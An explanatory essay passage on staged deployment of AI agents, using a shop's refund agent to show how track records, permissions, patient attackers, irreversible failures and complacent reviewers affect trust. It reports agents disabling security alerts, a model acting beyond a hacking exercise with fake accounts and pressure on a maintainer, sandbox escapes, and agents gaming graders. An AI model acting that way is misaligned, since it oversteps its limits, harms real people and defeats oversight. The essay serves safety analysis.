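More encouragingly, the table shows that the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that honesty was what counted. Supervision can work on such a model if the supervisors reward the right things and the model expects them to continue doing so. The shop can therefore judge the agent by later results that the agent can't influence, such as warehouse records of whether returned goods were damaged and bank reports of disputed payments. Waiting 30 days for these results makes the trial longer, but it lets the shop check that refunds were correct and didn't just look correct.

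Grader-pleasing undermines a gate based on approvals much more than one based on outcomes. It is also a reason never to let an agent choose which of its cases people review, write the tests for its own gate, or approve a promotion for itself or another copy of the same model. No number of approvals would justify any of these, because the agent would then control how its work is measured.

### New permissions create new opportunities

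The chance that an agent does a particular kind of harm is the chance that it gets an opportunity times the chance that it then takes it. An agent without the necessary permission never gets the opportunity, so its clean record is almost no evidence of how likely it would be to take one.

OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent took this to cover notifications from the monitoring system too, and disabled security alerts. An agent with no access to the alerts could have misread the same instruction every day without anyone noticing, and its operator would have recorded those days as successes.

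In June 2026, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low, similar to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8. The next month, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and with Anthropic's usual security safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) says that in the worst case, the model used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting its malicious code. No real-world harm resulted.

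A hacking test without safeguards differs greatly from ordinary use, so the rate of one run in five is not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour. The June assessment may have been accurate for the situations it covered, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to decide whether to give the model open internet access.

Asking the model beforehand wouldn't have settled the question either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results for other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought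 it was in a simulation, and an operator should apply the same rule to a pilot.

Good conduct carries over to some extent. In tests, Mythos 5 used files or login credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A fall that large probably reflects some real change in how the model treats limits, although the newer model was also more suspicious that it was being tested.

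Some permissions come in degrees, and an agent's past record is useful when deciding whether to extend them. Raising the refund limit of a shop's agent from $50 to $200 extends a permission it already has. Letting it change customers' bank details is a new kind of permission, and a record of 3,000 good refunds is hardly relevant to it. The shop could first connect the agent to a dummy version of the bank-details tool, which records attempts but changes nothing. If the agent misuses the dummy, the shop finds the problem before any real details are changed. If it doesn't, it may have recognised the dummy, so a person should still approve its first few hundred real changes.

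Good behaviour with one kind of permission may not carry over to another, so general good behaviour doesn't justify granting new kinds of permission, although staging is commonly used this way. Staging is still useful if each new kind of permission gets its own trial, within limits that work however the agent behaves. AISI drew the same conclusion about its test environments after the July incident.

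On this view, no record of good behaviour can justify giving an agent the power to obtain more permissions, for example by creating accounts, installing tools or approving access requests. That power would give the agent opportunities that nobody had listed and so nobody could have tested.

### Attackers who wait

An attacker who finds a way to hijack an agent doesn't have to use it immediately. Suppose someone discovers a complaint that makes the refund agent pay out its whole daily cap before staff notice. If the cap is $1,000, he can steal that much today, but he may wait if he expects the shop to raise the cap to $5,000 in three months.

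Waiting is risky for him because the shop may fix the weakness first. If the chance of a fix is 20% each month, the weakness has about a 51% chance of lasting three months (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and waiting is worth about $2,560 on average. He should therefore wait, and the shop's record stays clean in the meantime.

If the shop raises the cap to only $1,500, waiting is worth about $770, so he does better by stealing $1,000 immediately. Waiting is more profitable when the cap grows faster than the trick's chance of survival shrinks. Small increases therefore limit the loss from each attack and encourage attackers to reveal themselves early, while the losses are still small. Finding weaknesses faster also encourages them to come forward early, as does paying people to report weaknesses, since a reward of $3,000 would be worth more than waiting, even to a completely selfish person.

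This example simplifies the attacker, who knows the shop's plans and can strike only once. Real attackers may be in a hurry or may never have heard of the shop. But the thieves who robbed Binance gathered information about its staff months before they used its internal AI tool, so such patience is realistic when the prize is large enough.

Before promoting an agent to the next stage, an operator can also have its red team attack a sandboxed copy that already has that stage's permissions. The red team then has the same targets a criminal would have after promotion. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, the operator should clear or check them before widening its access, because an attacker may have planted an instruction in them during the quiet early stage.

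Singh proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who waits. This supports permanently restricting certain combinations of permissions. An agent that reads messages from strangers should never be able to send unlimited money to new accounts or private records to arbitrary addresses, however long it has gone without an incident. The operator can remove whichever part of the combination is least disruptive to remove.

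### Failures too large to learn from

Staged deployment relies on making mistakes early and correcting them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this can't work for the most dangerous AI. While an AI is too weak to overpower humanity, people can study its failures and try again. Once an AI is strong enough, a failure could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct it. Any method for controlling such an AI would have to work the first time it mattered, even though people could have tested it only on weaker systems.

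A weaker AI can't escape or seize control, so its good behaviour may reflect a lack of opportunity and may not predict how a stronger AI will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. They conclude that nobody should build superhuman AI with anything like current methods, and call for an international halt.

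Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the first critical attempt has to succeed. But he argues that researchers can still learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then, as they do in other sciences. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) makes a related case for iterative deployment. The company used to imagine a single moment when AI would become able to solve world-changing problems, which was partly why it was cautious with GPT-2. It now expects AI systems to improve continuously, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

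The disagreement is mostly about how much the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. If abilities grow smoothly and dangerous tendencies appear in mild forms first, iterative deployment gives useful warnings. The break-in at Hugging Face could be one, since OpenAI's agents did serious but limited damage and the company tightened its controls afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the incident shows how easily developers misjudge what their agents can do, and that a stronger system might not leave time to fix the mistake.

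OpenAI also acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that some failures may be too rare to appear in routine use or "too consequential to risk appearing in deployment". It therefore has other AI agents search for them by altering tasks and environments until the model misbehaves. These searches can find serious failures without causing real harm, but the model may again notice that the environment is artificial. OpenAI adds that evidence that was good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

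Neither side has shown how smooth the progression from early to later stages will be. The case for iteration is strong if early failures are smaller versions of later ones, but weak if the first serious failure would also leave people unable to respond.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about the survival of humanity, but the same logic applies on a smaller scale to an ordinary operator. With some permissions, a single failure can leave the operator no chance to apply what it learned. If an agent erases the only copy of a hospital's patient records, the hospital can't restore them and promote the agent more carefully next time. No single hospital could run a trial long enough to show that such a failure was rare enough.

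Staged deployment can work even when a mistake causes irreversible harm. If a surgical robot's mistake kills a patient, the hospital can stop using the robot, investigate and protect the next patient. But a company that updates the same robot in 1,000 hospitals in one night gives up most of the benefit of staging.

If a failure would end the chance to correct it, the objection means that staged deployment can't justify granting the permission that makes it possible. The operator needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, such as a backup that the agent can't reach. If no such safeguard exists, the operator should permanently withhold the permission, for example to override a chemical plant's emergency shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the objection earlier, to the decision to build a superhuman AI at all.

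### Organisations that relax

The last objection concerns the people who decide whether an agent moves to the next stage. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the shuttle Challenger on an unusually cold morning in January 1986. A rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed, and all seven people on board died.

NASA had known about damage to these seals since 1981. The designers hadn't expected hot gas to reach the seals, but after it damaged one on the second shuttle flight, engineers analysed the problem and judged it acceptable. More flights came back with damaged seals, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the managers mostly followed their procedures, and that over several years they came to accept evidence that would have alarmed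 everyone at the start.

Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing a crew. By the method used for the refund agent, that record was consistent with a failure rate as high as 12%. Even if the shuttle failed on average once in 25 launches, it would have had a 38% chance of completing all 24. Yet the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates within NASA ranged from one failure in 100 launches to one in 100,000, and that the more optimistic figures came from managers.

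An operator can also mistake near misses for evidence of safety. If the payment system blocks an oversized refund every week and nothing bad follows, staff may stop reading the alerts, and after a year they may cite the lack of losses as a reason to raise the limit.

Individual reviewers relax too. Approval fatigue is one form of this, and experiments on other kinds of automation suggest that reliability makes people less careful. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing.

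Expertise only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI. The most experienced group classified about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%. Experienced reviewers may therefore miss even the worst mistakes of an agent that has earned a good reputation.

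Frequent small updates make it harder to notice how far standards have moved. When Anthropic releases a model, it explains what has changed since its last case for the model's safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likes this format but fears that it could sustain old arguments "past their point of credulity", because each change looks too small to matter. He tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low, but he objects to the method. He also asks what test results would have changed Anthropic's mind about the model's hacking and biological abilities. Before each trial, operators should be able to say what test results would change their minds about their own agents.

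Organisations sometimes become stricter over time. Utah tightened its gate for Doctronic during the pilot, even though nobody had reported a serious injury. The experiment with changing reliability also suggests that planting wrong refunds among the real ones could help keep reviewers alert, as well as measuring how alert they are. Operators can therefore manage complacency, but they have to keep working at it for as long as the agent is in use.

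On this view, no track record justifies removing the independent checks that helped to produce it. The shop can replace a person's approval with later review and firm payment limits, but the agent's success isn't a reason to stop planting mistakes, investigating near misses or practising manual refunds. Any change to the gate's thresholds during a trial should take effect only in the next trial.
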